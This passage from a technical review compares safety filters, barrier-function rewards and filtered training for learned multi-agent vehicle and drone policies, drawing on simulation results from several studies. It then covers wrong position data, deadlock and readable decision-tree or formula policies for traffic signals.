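- All cars cooperate and exchange their states, routes and dimensions by radio, without loss or delay.

The guarantee does not cover a cyclist without a radio. The proof also applies only at the control steps, not between them, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.4 metres from one step to the next. It does not establish liveness, meaning that vehicles eventually reach their destinations.

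### How the filters compare in simulation

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on digital maps of a roundabout and a junction without traffic lights, both in Aachen, Germany. To challenge it, they chose ten policies from early in training, which drove fast and collided often. They ran each policy three times on each map, with 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the junction. Each run lasted one simulated minute, and there were 60 runs for each filter.

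They compared BH-CBF with several alternatives, including model predictive shielding, which also predicts whether the cars could still brake safely after the proposed action. If they could, it leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it uses the fallback manoeuvre instead. This method needs no optimisation, but it can switch abruptly from a mild action to full braking. Garg and colleagues describe a multi-agent version that sends only the endangered agents into the fallback. That version needs a central computer, whereas the one in this test ran separately on each car.

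In the table, an agent-step is one car driving for 0.1 seconds, and a crash between two cars counts as two collisions.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified states | Fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Five filters with a one-step condition | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.75 to 1.12 |
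| Backup CBF with a fixed prediction length | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| BH-CBF with each pair's margin split in half | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| BH-CBF on a central computer | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| BH-CBF | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

All five one-step filters had collisions, each after a step in which the quadratic program had no solution. One of them, BH-CBF with only the condition changed, had 0.61 collisions per kilometre. A version that kept the long prediction but replaced the rectangles with rounded shapes had none. The prediction therefore prevents the collisions, while the exact shapes mainly reduce fallbacks, from 6.9 to 3.3 per 1,000 agent-steps.

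The two filters that split the margin in half also had no collisions, but in some runs they left the certified states, where full braking guarantees safety. The collision count alone would not have shown that these runs had lost this guarantee.

With model predictive shielding, a car switched to the fallback manoeuvre about once every 1.5 seconds, compared with once every 30 seconds with BH-CBF. Almost as many cars reached their exits with shielding as with BH-CBF. In this test, cars braked suddenly less often with BH-CBF than with the simpler method, but BH-CBF did not reduce collisions or clearly increase throughput.

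BH-CBF also scales to more cars than the centralised version. With 50 cars on the roundabout, it took an average of 8 milliseconds of computing time per step, assuming each car has its own computer. The centralised filter exceeded the available 100 milliseconds with 20 or more cars. Fifty cars are far fewer than the 1,024 agents in Zhang and colleagues' work, but BH-CBF checks every action against the exact conditions.

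### What a barrier-based reward adds

A filter corrects a policy's actions but doesn't improve the policy itself, so a policy that always relies on the filter can keep proposing dangerous actions. Researchers therefore also use barrier functions to calculate rewards during training.

An ordinary safety reward penalises a small distance or a short time to collision. It reacts to the situation the cars are in, and the designer has to choose suitable thresholds. A barrier-based reward measures by how much the cars' proposed actions violate the barrier condition. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, use the penalty

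$$\rho(\psi)=-\min\left\{\max\left\{-\frac{\psi}{\psi_{\text{th}}},\,0\right\},\,1\right\},$$

where ψ is negative if the actions violate the condition. With the threshold $\psi_{\text{th}}$ at 0.2, a value of −0.05 costs 0.25 points, and anything below −0.2 costs 1 point. Actions that meet the condition cost nothing, even if the cars are close together.

Xu and Alrifaee tested this reward at a simulated junction with model-sized cars driving at up to 1 metre per second. Each policy scored a point for every car that reached its exit and lost one for every collision, with a small deduction for uncomfortable driving. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the score was 7.2 with the barrier-based reward, −2.3 with the reward based on time to collision and −2.8 with the reward based on distance. With the best threshold for each reward, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5. The barrier-based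 reward was only slightly better than a well-tuned reward based on time to collision, but it needed much less tuning.

That study used a one-step condition. The advantage almost disappeared when Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with full-sized cars on the Aachen maps. Without a filter, policies trained with the one-step reward had 0.71 collisions per kilometre on the map they had trained on, compared with 0.86 for policies trained with the time-to-collision reward. On the other map, the one-step policies had more collisions, at 1.61 per kilometre compared with 1.27.

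A reward based on the BH-CBF condition made a much larger difference. It penalises an action as soon as braking can no longer keep the cars safe, or if the backup value falls too fast. If the backup value for two cars is 2 metres and λ is 0.2, the next value must be at least 1.6 metres. An action that lowers it to 1 metre falls 0.6 metres short. The reward divides this shortfall by 2.8 metres, the most the gap could shrink in one step, giving a penalty of about 0.2. Policies trained this way had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map they were trained on, and about as many cars reached their exits as with the other rewards.

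These policies still had 0.59 collisions per kilometre on the unfamiliar map. A barrier-based reward is only a penalty, and the theorem doesn't apply without the filter.

### Training with the filter switched on

Xu and colleagues then continued training the ten unsafe policies with the filter active. The cars carried out the filtered actions, and each policy received a penalty proportional to how much the filter had changed its proposed action. They trained each policy on both maps, which gave 20 training runs.

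No collisions occurred in any of these runs. The researchers then switched the filter off to test what the policies had learned, and found that the policies' collision rate had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. Policies that had continued training without a filter, using the reward based on time to collision, averaged 2.29 collisions per kilometre during training and ended at 0.59. Training without a filter but with the BH-CBF reward produced policies about as safe as those trained with the filter, but with 0.96 collisions per kilometre during training.

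The choice between the filters that predict full braking mattered little here, since training with model predictive shielding also ended at 0.04. When switched on again, the BH-CBF filter changed 6.1% of the improved policies' actions, down from 13.7%, and fallbacks became about 13 times rarer.

Kushwaha and colleagues suggested gradually removing a shield as the policies become safer. These results are a reason not to remove it completely for cars, because 0.04 collisions per kilometre is still one every 25 kilometres.

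### A roundabout without right of way

In the last test, Xu and colleagues compared the filtered policies with human drivers on the same roundabout. They used drone recordings of 1,264 cars and vans, which together drove 115 kilometres. For each recorded vehicle, they simulated one that entered at the same time and speed and followed the same route, but a policy and the filter controlled it. They excluded periods with pedestrians or other road users that the method can't control.

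No simulated vehicle collided, and all stayed in certified states throughout. However, 115 kilometres of driving is far too little to establish a crash rate. The median travel time fell by 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Only 2.0% of the simulated vehicles stopped before entering the roundabout, compared with 13.8% of the human-driven ones.

About 90% of the time saved came from the approach to the roundabout. A human driver was more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating vehicle only if it was more than 3.9 seconds away, compared with 1.4 seconds for the policies. The policies can use such short gaps partly because each car has access to the others' routes, whereas a human driver often can't tell whether a circulating car is about to leave.

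The policies also kept smaller distances between vehicles, and their motion was much less smooth. The median jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes, was about four times that of the human drivers. Neither the reward nor the filter penalises jerk.

The shorter travel times also depend on ignoring a traffic rule. Vehicles in the roundabout have the right of way, but BH-CBF doesn't encode this rule and permits every entry it can certify as safe. In one scene, a car entered just ahead of a circulating car, which had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. The human driver in the recording had waited 5.4 seconds for that car and two others to pass. The early entry was safe because the circulating car ran the same filter and braked.

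## Do the guarantees hold when data are wrong, limits conflict or others do not cooperate?

Xu and colleagues' guarantee against collisions holds only if all vehicles cooperate, move as the model predicts and exchange data without loss or delay. These conditions are hard to meet with drones and small aircraft, which often get one another's positions only from radio messages. Some cannot stop in the air, and competing companies may operate them.

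### How learned policies keep aircraft apart

Aviation researchers call this task separation assurance. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulates delivery drones on fixed routes that cross and merge. The drones cruise at 20 metres per second and can avoid one another only by changing speed. Once a second, each drone's policy keeps its speed the same, or raises or lowers it by about 2.6 metres per second. Any two drones should stay at least 100 metres apart, and the researchers count anything closer as a near mid-air collision.

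Each drone broadcasts its position under Remote ID, the American identification system for drones. It gets that position from satellite navigation, without the radar checks used in commercial aviation. Where tall buildings reflect or block the satellite signals, a drone may have wrong positions for itself and all its neighbours at once.

Learned policies rarely fail in simulation when positions are correct. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2025) assumed error-free positions. They trained a policy on two crossing routes and tested it on three unfamiliar layouts, counting a near-collision when aircraft came within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other. Their preferred version averaged between 0 and 0.003 near-collisions per episode, depending on the layout. It was worse at keeping aircraft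 5 nautical miles apart. On randomly drawn routes, pairs of aircraft spent a combined 26 minutes per episode closer than that, compared with 30 seconds where three routes merged into one. Aziz and Wei suspect that speed changes alone are not enough on random routes.

### Correcting the action or the observation

Zongo and Wei took a policy trained on correct positions and asked how a filter could protect it from wrong ones. Their error model is

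$$o=(1-R)\,s+R\,\xi,\qquad |\xi-s|\le\kappa,$$

where $s$ is the true state, $o$ is what the drone observes and ξ is a false state. The bound κ is 60 metres for each horizontal coordinate and 2 metres per second for speed. The severity $R$ runs from 0 to 1, so at $R$ = 0.5 a coordinate can be wrong by up to 30 metres. To cover deliberate interference as well as poor reception, the model chooses the errors that best hide a danger, for example by making two drones appear farther apart.

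The filter has no access to the true severity, so the designer sets an assumed maximum. If that maximum is 0.7, each drone may be up to 42 metres from its reported position in each coordinate, so the filter's calculations shift both drones towards each other by that much. A pair that appears 170 metres apart along an east–west line might be only 86 metres apart.

Zongo and Wei compared two uses of this worst case. An action filter lets the policy respond to the uncorrected observation, then checks the chosen action in the worst-case state. It uses the barrier function

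$$h=\lVert r\rVert^2-100^2+\alpha\,r^{\top}v,$$

where $r$ is the relative position, $v$ is the relative velocity and α is a weight in seconds. The last term is negative when the drones are approaching each other. An observation filter instead gives the worst-case state to the policy and carries out whatever action the policy chooses.

The action filter made no measurable difference. The observation filter reduced near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over all severities. The table gives near-collisions per episode at several severities, with an assumed maximum of 0.7 and about 65 drones in each episode.

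| Severity $R$ | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The one-step filters in the roundabout failed when no control met their condition. The drone filter almost always had an action available that met its condition, but choosing it didn't help. Zongo and Wei explain that the policy resolves a conflict over many steps, and a filter that looks one second ahead interrupts the manoeuvre. The filter also predicts only the drone's own change of speed, although its neighbour may change speed in the same second.

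The result also depends on α. For two drones 250 metres apart that approach each other at 20 metres per second, $h$ is 27,500 with α = 5 and −47,500 with α = 20. With the larger weight, the state counts as unsafe even though the drones are still 7.5 seconds from the 100-metre limit. With α = 20, the action filter did worse than no filter, while the observation filter worked about equally well with every weight.

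With correct data, the observation filter increased near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. Over 100 episodes that is eight events instead of two, too few to measure the increase precisely. The assumed maximum also has to suit the location. When Zongo and Wei set it to 0.1, the filter helped little at severities of 0.25 and above. When they set it to 1, the filter caused false alarms. Both filters assume that the drones' headings are correct.

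The observation filter has no safety proof of its own, because its effect depends on how a neural network responds to the corrected positions. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that an aviation authority that demands a formal proof might still prefer the action filter.

### Training with false positions

Another option is to prepare the policy for wrong data before it flies. In Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, $R$ is a probability. At each step the observation is correct with probability $1-R$, and otherwise the simulator replaces it with a false one. To choose the false observation, the simulator uses the critic's estimate $V$ of the expected return:

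$$\Xi=S-\kappa\odot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big).$$

The formula shifts every number in the true state $S$ by its maximum error, in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. If the estimate falls as a neighbour's eastward coordinate rises, the false observation places that neighbour 60 metres farther east. Zongo and colleagues prove that, for small errors and a smooth critic, the resulting estimate is close to the lowest that any permitted error could produce.

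The observation with the lowest estimate makes the traffic look bad, but it doesn't necessarily lead the policy to the worst action. Zongo and Wei's error model instead makes dangerous traffic look harmless, so a policy that handles one kind of error may not handle the other.

Training adds one penalty when the policy responds differently to the true and the false observation, and another when it departs from the original policy on correct data. Without the second penalty, the drones had many near-collisions even when all position data were correct.

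The researchers also prove a bound on how much wrong data can cost. Let $B$ limit the average KL divergence between the policy's responses to true and false observations, and let $Q_{\max}$ be the largest expected return, positive or negative, that any action can have. The expected loss is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}.$$

With γ = 0.99, $R$ = 0.35 and $B$ = 0.01, the bound on the loss of reward is 4.9 $Q_{\max}$. This is too loose to be useful, because returns lie between $-Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ and the loss can therefore never exceed 2 $Q_{\max}$. The bound becomes useful only when the policy responds almost identically to true and false data. Even then, it does not limit collisions.

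In simulation, the original policy had almost no near-collisions up to $R$ ≈ 0.25, but about 18 per episode at 0.95. The retrained policy had almost none up to 0.35 and about 5 per episode at 0.95. Zongo and colleagues compared the retrained policy only with the original, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with their false observations works better than training with random noise.

They also draw a new, independent error at each step. In practice, errors from interference often persist and drift smoothly, which makes them harder to recognise. Zongo and colleagues expect their method's advantage to shrink in such cases.

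### One neighbour requires speed, another requires braking

Even with perfect data, limits that a vehicle can meet separately may be impossible to meet together. Suppose drone A flies at 20 metres per second, with drone B 130 metres ahead flying at 15 and drone C 130 metres behind flying at 25. A must slow down to stay 100 metres from B, and speed up to stay 100 metres from C. A could do either alone, because it can match a neighbour's speed within about two seconds. But to meet both limits, A needs at least 200 metres between B and C, and that distance starts at 260 metres and shrinks by 10 metres every second. After six seconds, A must break one of the limits unless B or C has changed speed.

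Vehicles sometimes start cooperating too late to stay safely apart. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) simulates three air taxis that start in a state where every pair could still avoid a collision. All three try to stay apart, yet they come closer than the required distance. Researchers call a region of such states a "leaky corner".

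BH-CBF avoids this problem because it tests one fallback for all cars together, and stationary cars satisfy every limit at once. An air taxi in winged flight has no such fallback because it must keep flying at 30 metres per second or more.

For a single pair, Choi and colleagues can calculate exactly which states are safe. They define

$$V=\max_{a_i,a_j}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ \operatorname{dist}(t),\qquad B=V-r_{\text{safe}}.$$

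$V$ is the smallest distance the two aircraft will reach if both maneuver optimally to stay apart, and $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the required distance. If $B$ is at least zero, the pair can stay safe, and $B$ can serve as a barrier function.

The calculation for two air taxis took less than an hour on one graphics processor. It covers five quantities: two coordinates for the relative position, the relative heading and two speeds. A third aircraft would raise the number to nine. On a grid with 50 values for each quantity, two aircraft have about 312 million states and three have about 2 quadrillion.

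### Avoid the crowd, then handle the most urgent pair

Choi and colleagues therefore try to keep a third aircraft away from any encounter. They calculate a conflict range, beyond which an aircraft can avoid a neighbour whatever that neighbour does. If aircraft must stay 2,200 feet apart, the conflict range is 4,600 feet, or 1.4 kilometres.

During training, a policy receives no penalty for having one neighbour within this range. If there are two or more, it receives a penalty that grows the closer they are and the faster they approach. The policy therefore learns to avoid crowded encounters but can still pass a single aircraft without unnecessary detours.

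In flight, each aircraft selects the neighbour with the lowest value of $B$. A safety filter then calculates the smallest change to both aircraft's actions that keeps the pair safe. If the two aircraft have selected each other, both solve the same problem and each carries out its own part of the solution.

Choi and colleagues prove that if an aircraft has at most one neighbour within the conflict range and the two can still avoid each other, manoeuvres exist that keep the aircraft clear of all its neighbours. The proof doesn't rule out a collision between two of those neighbours as they manoeuvre, which the researchers describe as an open problem. The ranking can also lead aircraft A to select B while B selects C. B then carries out its part of the solution for C, and A cannot count on the help that its own calculation assumes. The method's guarantee covers only encounters between two aircraft.

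This limitation caused no trouble in simulations with small drones, which can stop. Choi and colleagues trained policies with four drones and tested them with eight that had to exchange places between two lines. No pair came too close, whereas drones were too close in 8.8% of the recorded moments with a hand-designed barrier function and in 9.1% with a learned one, which had no model of how the drones move.

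The researchers also flew three real Crazyflie drones through two shared waypoints. The drones finished in 13 seconds with a policy trained with the filter and in 25 seconds with one trained without it. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint, so the drone had to come round again. A camera system supplied the positions, so the experiment did not test onboard sensors.

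Air taxis were a harder case. Choi and colleagues simulated peak traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area, with either 8 aircraft merging into one corridor or 16 in two crossing corridors. The table gives the mean travel time and the share of recorded moments in which aircraft were too close.

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
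| Without the filter | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| With the filter, no penalty for crowding | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| With both | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method was the fastest in both scenarios, but at the crossing it was hardly safer than a policy trained without regard for safety. Near-collisions, which the pairwise proof does not rule out, still occurred in both scenarios.

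Existing collision-avoidance systems for airliners also assume that a conflict involves no more than two aircraft, and earlier planning normally keeps a third away. Choi and colleagues caution that this arrangement does not carry over directly to dense air-taxi traffic, where an aircraft may meet several others at once. They present their simulations as emergencies in which congestion coincides with a loss of central control, and they expect a fully working traffic management system to be safer and more efficient than those simulations.

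### Fleets that keep their policies private

In the studies described so far, all the aircraft run the same policy or the same filter, but companies that share airspace may refuse to reveal theirs. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates two companies with ten delivery drones each, flying routes that merge and cross over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Each fleet trains its own policy from its own experience and receives only the positions, speeds and headings that the other fleet broadcasts. No shield or filter checks the drones' actions.

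Sharifi and colleagues compared these policies with hand-written rules for changing speed. In some tests, fleet B's drones had a lower top speed (30 metres per second instead of 45) and a shorter sensing range.

| Fleet A | Fleet B | Near-collisions per episode | Completed flights out of 20 | Mean flight time, A and B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules, weaker drones | 0.77 | 18.53 | 5.88 and 7.13 |
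| Learned | Learned, weaker drones | 0.22 | 19.55 | 7.23 and 8.94 |
| Learned | Rules, weaker drones | 0.006 | 19.98 | 6.58 and 7.60 |
| Rules | Rules, equal drones | 0.53 | 19.42 | 5.05 and 5.05 |
| Learned | Learned, equal drones | 0.30 | 19.79 | 7.42 and 7.54 |
| Learned | Rules, equal drones | 0.14 | 19.90 | 5.46 and 5.02 |

Two separately trained policies had fewer near-collisions than two sets of rules, but their flights took longer. A learned policy paired with rules was the safest combination. A likely reason is that the rules stayed the same throughout training, so the learning fleet could adapt to them. Sharifi and colleagues tested each policy with the partner it had trained with, so the low near-collision rates may not carry over to a third company or to updated rules.

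Most remaining near-collisions between learned policies involved one drone from each company. This may have little to do with private policies, because each merging point joins one company's route to the other's.

The researchers conclude that the learned behaviour favours the fleet with stronger drones. That fleet's flights were shorter, but the gap was almost as large when both fleets followed the same rules, so much of it probably reflects the drones' top speeds. The results for equal drones are clearer evidence of unfairness, because the learning fleet took 9% longer than the fleet that followed rules. A company that trains its drones to avoid others may therefore have longer flights in order to keep both fleets safe.

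### Human drivers and pedestrians

Unlike a drone from another company, which broadcasts its position, a human driver may broadcast nothing. Nobody can inspect the driver's policy either, so the filter needs an assumption about what the driver might do.

The safest approach to neighbours that do not cooperate is to assume the worst case. Choi and colleagues describe a version of their filter that does this by permitting only actions that remain safe whatever the neighbour does within its physical limits. On a city street, a car driven under this assumption would have to move very slowly past every pedestrian who might step off the kerb, because it needs 16 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour when braking at 6 metres per second squared.

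The alternative is to predict how people will react. In dense traffic, a lane change is often possible only because the driver behind makes room. *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change* (Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg, 2026) includes such reactions in the barrier condition. Its filter predicts where the surrounding vehicles will be over a short period if they respond to the lane change. It treats the prediction error as a disturbance of limited size and keeps estimating that size as the car drives. According to Quan and colleagues, the method is less cautious than filters that ignore how other drivers react.

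The car's safety depends on the prediction error staying within the assumed limit. The error may exceed that limit if a distracted driver does not slow down at all. Pedestrians and cyclists can stop or turn suddenly, so the limit for them would have to be wide, which would make the filter nearly as cautious as one that assumes the worst case. The method protects a single car among human drivers, so it does not coordinate several learned policies in the same traffic.

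### Safe manoeuvres that block each other

Cautious filters can also bring traffic to a permanent halt. Suppose cars A and B have both stopped at a junction. A's policy proposes driving forward at 1 metre per second, but A's filter permits no speed above zero while B might enter, so it chooses the closest permitted speed, which is zero. B's filter does the same for B. Since neither car has moved, the next calculation is identical, and the cars wait for ever even though both filters are working correctly.

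*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) examines this effect for controllers based on barrier functions. These controllers can bring the system to a standstill on the boundary of the safe set, and some of these standstills are stable, so a small push does not get the system moving again. Xu and colleagues add that filters that treat vehicles as larger than they are can cause deadlock, because they leave too little room to pass.

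Simulations can hide deadlock. Aziz and Wei note that their aircraft's ability to hover may lead to deadlock, so their training environment removes any aircraft that is more than 20 minutes late. In the test with random routes, they also end the flight of any aircraft that is too close to another and can slow to a stop. The low near-collision rates therefore come from a simulation that removes blocked aircraft.

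One remedy is to decide in advance who should tend to give way. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, do this for warehouse robots whose corridors cross. A central computer chooses all the robots' accelerations. It keeps them close to the proposed values but adds a cost for each pair, which for two robots is

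$$(q_{12}+q_{21})\,u_1u_2+u_{\min}(q_{12}-q_{21})(u_1-u_2),$$

apart from a constant. Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the accelerations, $u_{\min}$ is the hardest braking, and the designer chooses the weights $q_{12}$ and $q_{21}$. With $u_{\min}$ = −2, $q_{12}$ = 0 and $q_{21}$ = 0.5, the second term is $u_1-u_2$. It is lower when robot 1 accelerates less than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to yield, even before a safety limit forces either robot to brake.

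Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions on the weights and the proposed accelerations that rule out deadlock for any number of robots. Because the weights express a preference rather than a fixed order, a robot that breaks down need not hold up all those behind it. They report that the robots still coordinated in simulation when some failed. The method requires identical robots on straight paths. It also allows limited violations of the barrier condition so that the optimization program always has a solution, and compensates with a larger safety margin.

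Robots without a central computer can detect a developing deadlock themselves. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) proposes an indicator of when they need to act. In *LIVEPOINT* (2025), a robot slightly changes its speed so that it and its neighbour no longer block each other. The paper includes a theorem that a suitable change always exists if no two robots have the same velocity. Two stopped cars both have a velocity of zero, so they still need a tie-breaker.

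## Can the learned policy itself be made readable?

Shields and safety filters correct what a neural network proposes, but the network stays as opaque as before. Some researchers therefore replace the network with a readable policy, either by training a small decision tree to imitate it or by searching for a readable rule from the start. In both cases the readable policy controls the signal or vehicle itself. It can differ from the network without misleading anyone, because it isn't used to explain the network's decisions. It should be judged by how well it performs and whether people can follow it.

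### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on an observation, such as "B is less than 20 metres from the junction", that ends in an action. Its depth is the largest number of tests on the way to an action. A tree of depth 4 has at most 15 tests and 16 end points, or leaves.

The simplest way to copy a network is to record its decisions and fit a decision tree to the recording. This often fails because the tree's small mistakes lead to situations the network never gets into. If the tree brakes slightly late, car A reaches the junction too fast, and the recording contains no example of what to do next.

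VIPER, a method from 2018 for single agents, solves this by letting the tree drive. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, describe its steps:

1. The latest tree controls the agent in a simulator, which records every situation that occurs. In the first round, the network is in control.
2. The network labels each situation with the action it would have chosen.
3. The program draws a training set from all the situations recorded so far, favouring those where a wrong action costs most.
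4. It fits a new small tree to this set and starts the next round.

At the end, the program keeps the tree that performs best in further simulated runs. The weight in the third step is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

the difference between the value of following the network and the value of the worst action. On an open road, the network's action might be worth 10 points and the worst action 9, which gives a weight of 1. In front of an occupied junction, braking might be worth 8 and accelerating −100, which gives a weight of 108. The second situation is then 108 times as likely to enter the training set. A small tree can't copy every decision, so the weights concentrate its few tests where mistakes are expensive.

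The tree also copies the network's bad behavior. If the network merges into tight gaps because the expected gain is +1, the tree learns from the labels to do the same. An engineer may now be able to find that rule in the tree and delete it.

### Trees that have to work together

Milani and colleagues extended VIPER to several agents in two ways. One of them, IVIPER, fits each agent's tree separately while the other agents follow their networks. The trees therefore first act together when they replace the whole team, and each tree's partners then make mistakes it didn't encounter in training.

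MAVIPER grows all the agents' trees together, adding one level to each in turn. Before it chooses the next test in one agent's tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do. It then drops training examples in which too few agents would act correctly, because one agent's correct action may achieve little if another does the wrong thing.

The tests used simple two-dimensional games and trees with a depth of up to 6. In one game, three agents spread out over three targets without colliding. In another, two slow predators chase two faster prey. In the third, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which one is real.

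When a depth-6 tree replaced a single agent's network, both MAVIPER and IVIPER kept at least 75% of the original performance in almost every case. When whole teams used trees, MAVIPER did better. Against a range of adversaries, defenders with depth-4 MAVIPER trees covered both targets in about 77% of episodes, compared with 33% for IVIPER.

MAVIPER is slow, however. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, needed almost six hours to extract trees for the game with three targets. Their own method, HYDRAVIPER, took under four minutes and performed equally well. It fits the trees separately, as IVIPER does, but from a training set that the whole team shares. Each situation has the weight

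$$w(\mathbf o)=\bar V(\mathbf o)-\min_{\mathbf a}\bar Q(\mathbf o,\mathbf a),$$

where $\mathbf o$ contains all agents' observations, $\mathbf a$ is the team's joint action and the bars denote averages over the team.

In the earlier junction example, the cars get 10 points if one goes, −100 if both go and −1 if both wait. Suppose the networks let A go first. IVIPER calculates the weight for A's tree with B waiting, so the worst A can do is wait too, which gives the situation a weight of 11. For B's tree the weight is 110, because B could drive into A. HYDRAVIPER uses the worst joint action, which gives a weight of 110 for both trees, so both learn from the situation equally often.

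Finding the worst joint action requires checking all of them, and in one of the tests seven signals had 1,944 joint actions. Dividing the signals into two groups of neighbours reduced this to 72 for the larger group and cut the running time by 20% without making the trees worse. HYDRAVIPER also saves simulator runs by running more of the final tests on promising trees than on poor ones.

### Results for traffic signals

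Chen, Milani and colleagues tested the three methods on two simulations of real streets. One covers three junctions in Cologne, with 4,494 vehicles in the morning rush hour, and the other covers seven junctions in Ingolstadt, with 3,031 vehicles in an afternoon hour. The trees had a depth of at most 4 and imitated MPLight, a neural controller whose signals share parameters.

| Controller | Cologne: queue length | Cologne: hours to extract | Ingolstadt: queue length | Ingolstadt: hours to extract |
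|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPLight | 18.9 | – | 23.0 | – |
| IVIPER | 22.1 | 9.4 | 21.5 | 21.0 |
| MAVIPER | 25.9 | 10.4 | 24.3 | 14.5 |
| HYDRAVIPER | 16.7 | 3.8 | 19.8 | 3.1 |
| HYDRAVIPER with a tenth of the simulator runs | 18.8 | 0.5 | 21.9 | 1.8 |

In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees produced queues 14% shorter than the network they imitated did. In Cologne, the difference was within the margin of error. The trees can outperform the network partly because HYDRAVIPER picks the best of 100 rounds by how well the trees control traffic, not by how closely they match the network. MAVIPER, which coordinated best in the games, did worst at traffic control.

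Trees fitted only to the network's own runs, without VIPER's repeated rounds and weights, produced an average queue length of 169 in Ingolstadt. Since a tree of this size can control the signals well, most of VIPER's success comes from how it collects and weights its examples.

### Policies that are readable from the start

A tree extracted after training doesn't help if the signal has to learn on the street, because an unreadable network would control the traffic in the meantime. Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2020), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, wanted a policy that is readable throughout training. Their policy scores every combination of compatible phases and gives the green light to the one with the highest score. They call a score $g$ regulatable if, for each measured quantity $s_i$, the derivative $\partial g/\partial s_i$ never changes sign. If a longer queue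 raises the score in one situation, it can't lower the score in another.

In one example, westbound traffic scores 22.53 points and keeps its green light, while eastbound traffic scores 19.31. The speed of cars approaching in the westbound left-turn lane contributes the most, at 11.04 points. The queue in the eastbound left-turn lane contributes 5.32 points. If that lane is too short for its queue, an engineer can increase the queue's weight, and a 61% increase would be enough to give eastbound traffic the green light.

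However, the definition doesn't require the sign to make sense, so a policy in which longer queues always lower a phase's priority would also be regulatable. Size is another problem, because the policy for a single large junction in Murray, Utah, has 352 adjustable parameters.

Other researchers search for much shorter rules. π-Light looks for small programs, and Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, look for formulas. Their search builds each formula from eight traffic measurements and simple operations such as multiplication and minimum, tries it out in a simulator and rewards it for short travel times. One formula for a junction in Hangzhou, China, is

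$$\text{priority}=LI\times DI^2.$$

$LI$ measures how full the incoming lane is. $DI$ is the share of all vehicles at the junction that are close enough to cross during one green phase. A lane with $LI$ = 0.3 and $DI$ = 0.2 has a priority of 0.012. A lane with $LI$ = 0.2 and $DI$ = 0.4 has a priority of 0.032, so it comes first even though it is emptier. The priority of a phase is the sum of the priorities of all the movements it allows, and every junction uses the same formula.

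*Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of search with imitation. A large language model writes scoring formulas but does not control the signal. A review rejects formulas that break basic principles of traffic control. The method then adds a fixed bonus or penalty for each phase to make each formula agree with a trained network as often as possible, and ranks the results by that agreement and by travel time.

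Soft decision trees are another option. In an ordinary tree, each test has a definite outcome, so training can't improve the tree through small adjustments. A soft tree follows each branch with some probability, which training can adjust gradually, as with a neural network. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes how to train a soft tree as an actor, convert it into an ordinary tree and remove unimportant parts.

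Each frozen test can combine several measurements. For a drone, a test might be "distance minus five times the closing speed is above 40", which is harder to read than a test on distance alone. Freezing can also change the policy, because the frozen tree always takes a branch that had a probability of 0.55. The method has been applied to bridge maintenance, which gives little evidence of how well it would keep aircraft apart.

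### Checking a three-rule signal policy

For another junction in Hangzhou, Xie and colleagues obtained a policy that scores each phase with three rules. The rules use pressure, which is the queue before the junction minus the queue on the road beyond it, scaled to a small number:

1. Add up the pressures of all movements that the phase allows.
2. Add the highest of these pressures again.
3. Add a small bonus if the phase is already green.

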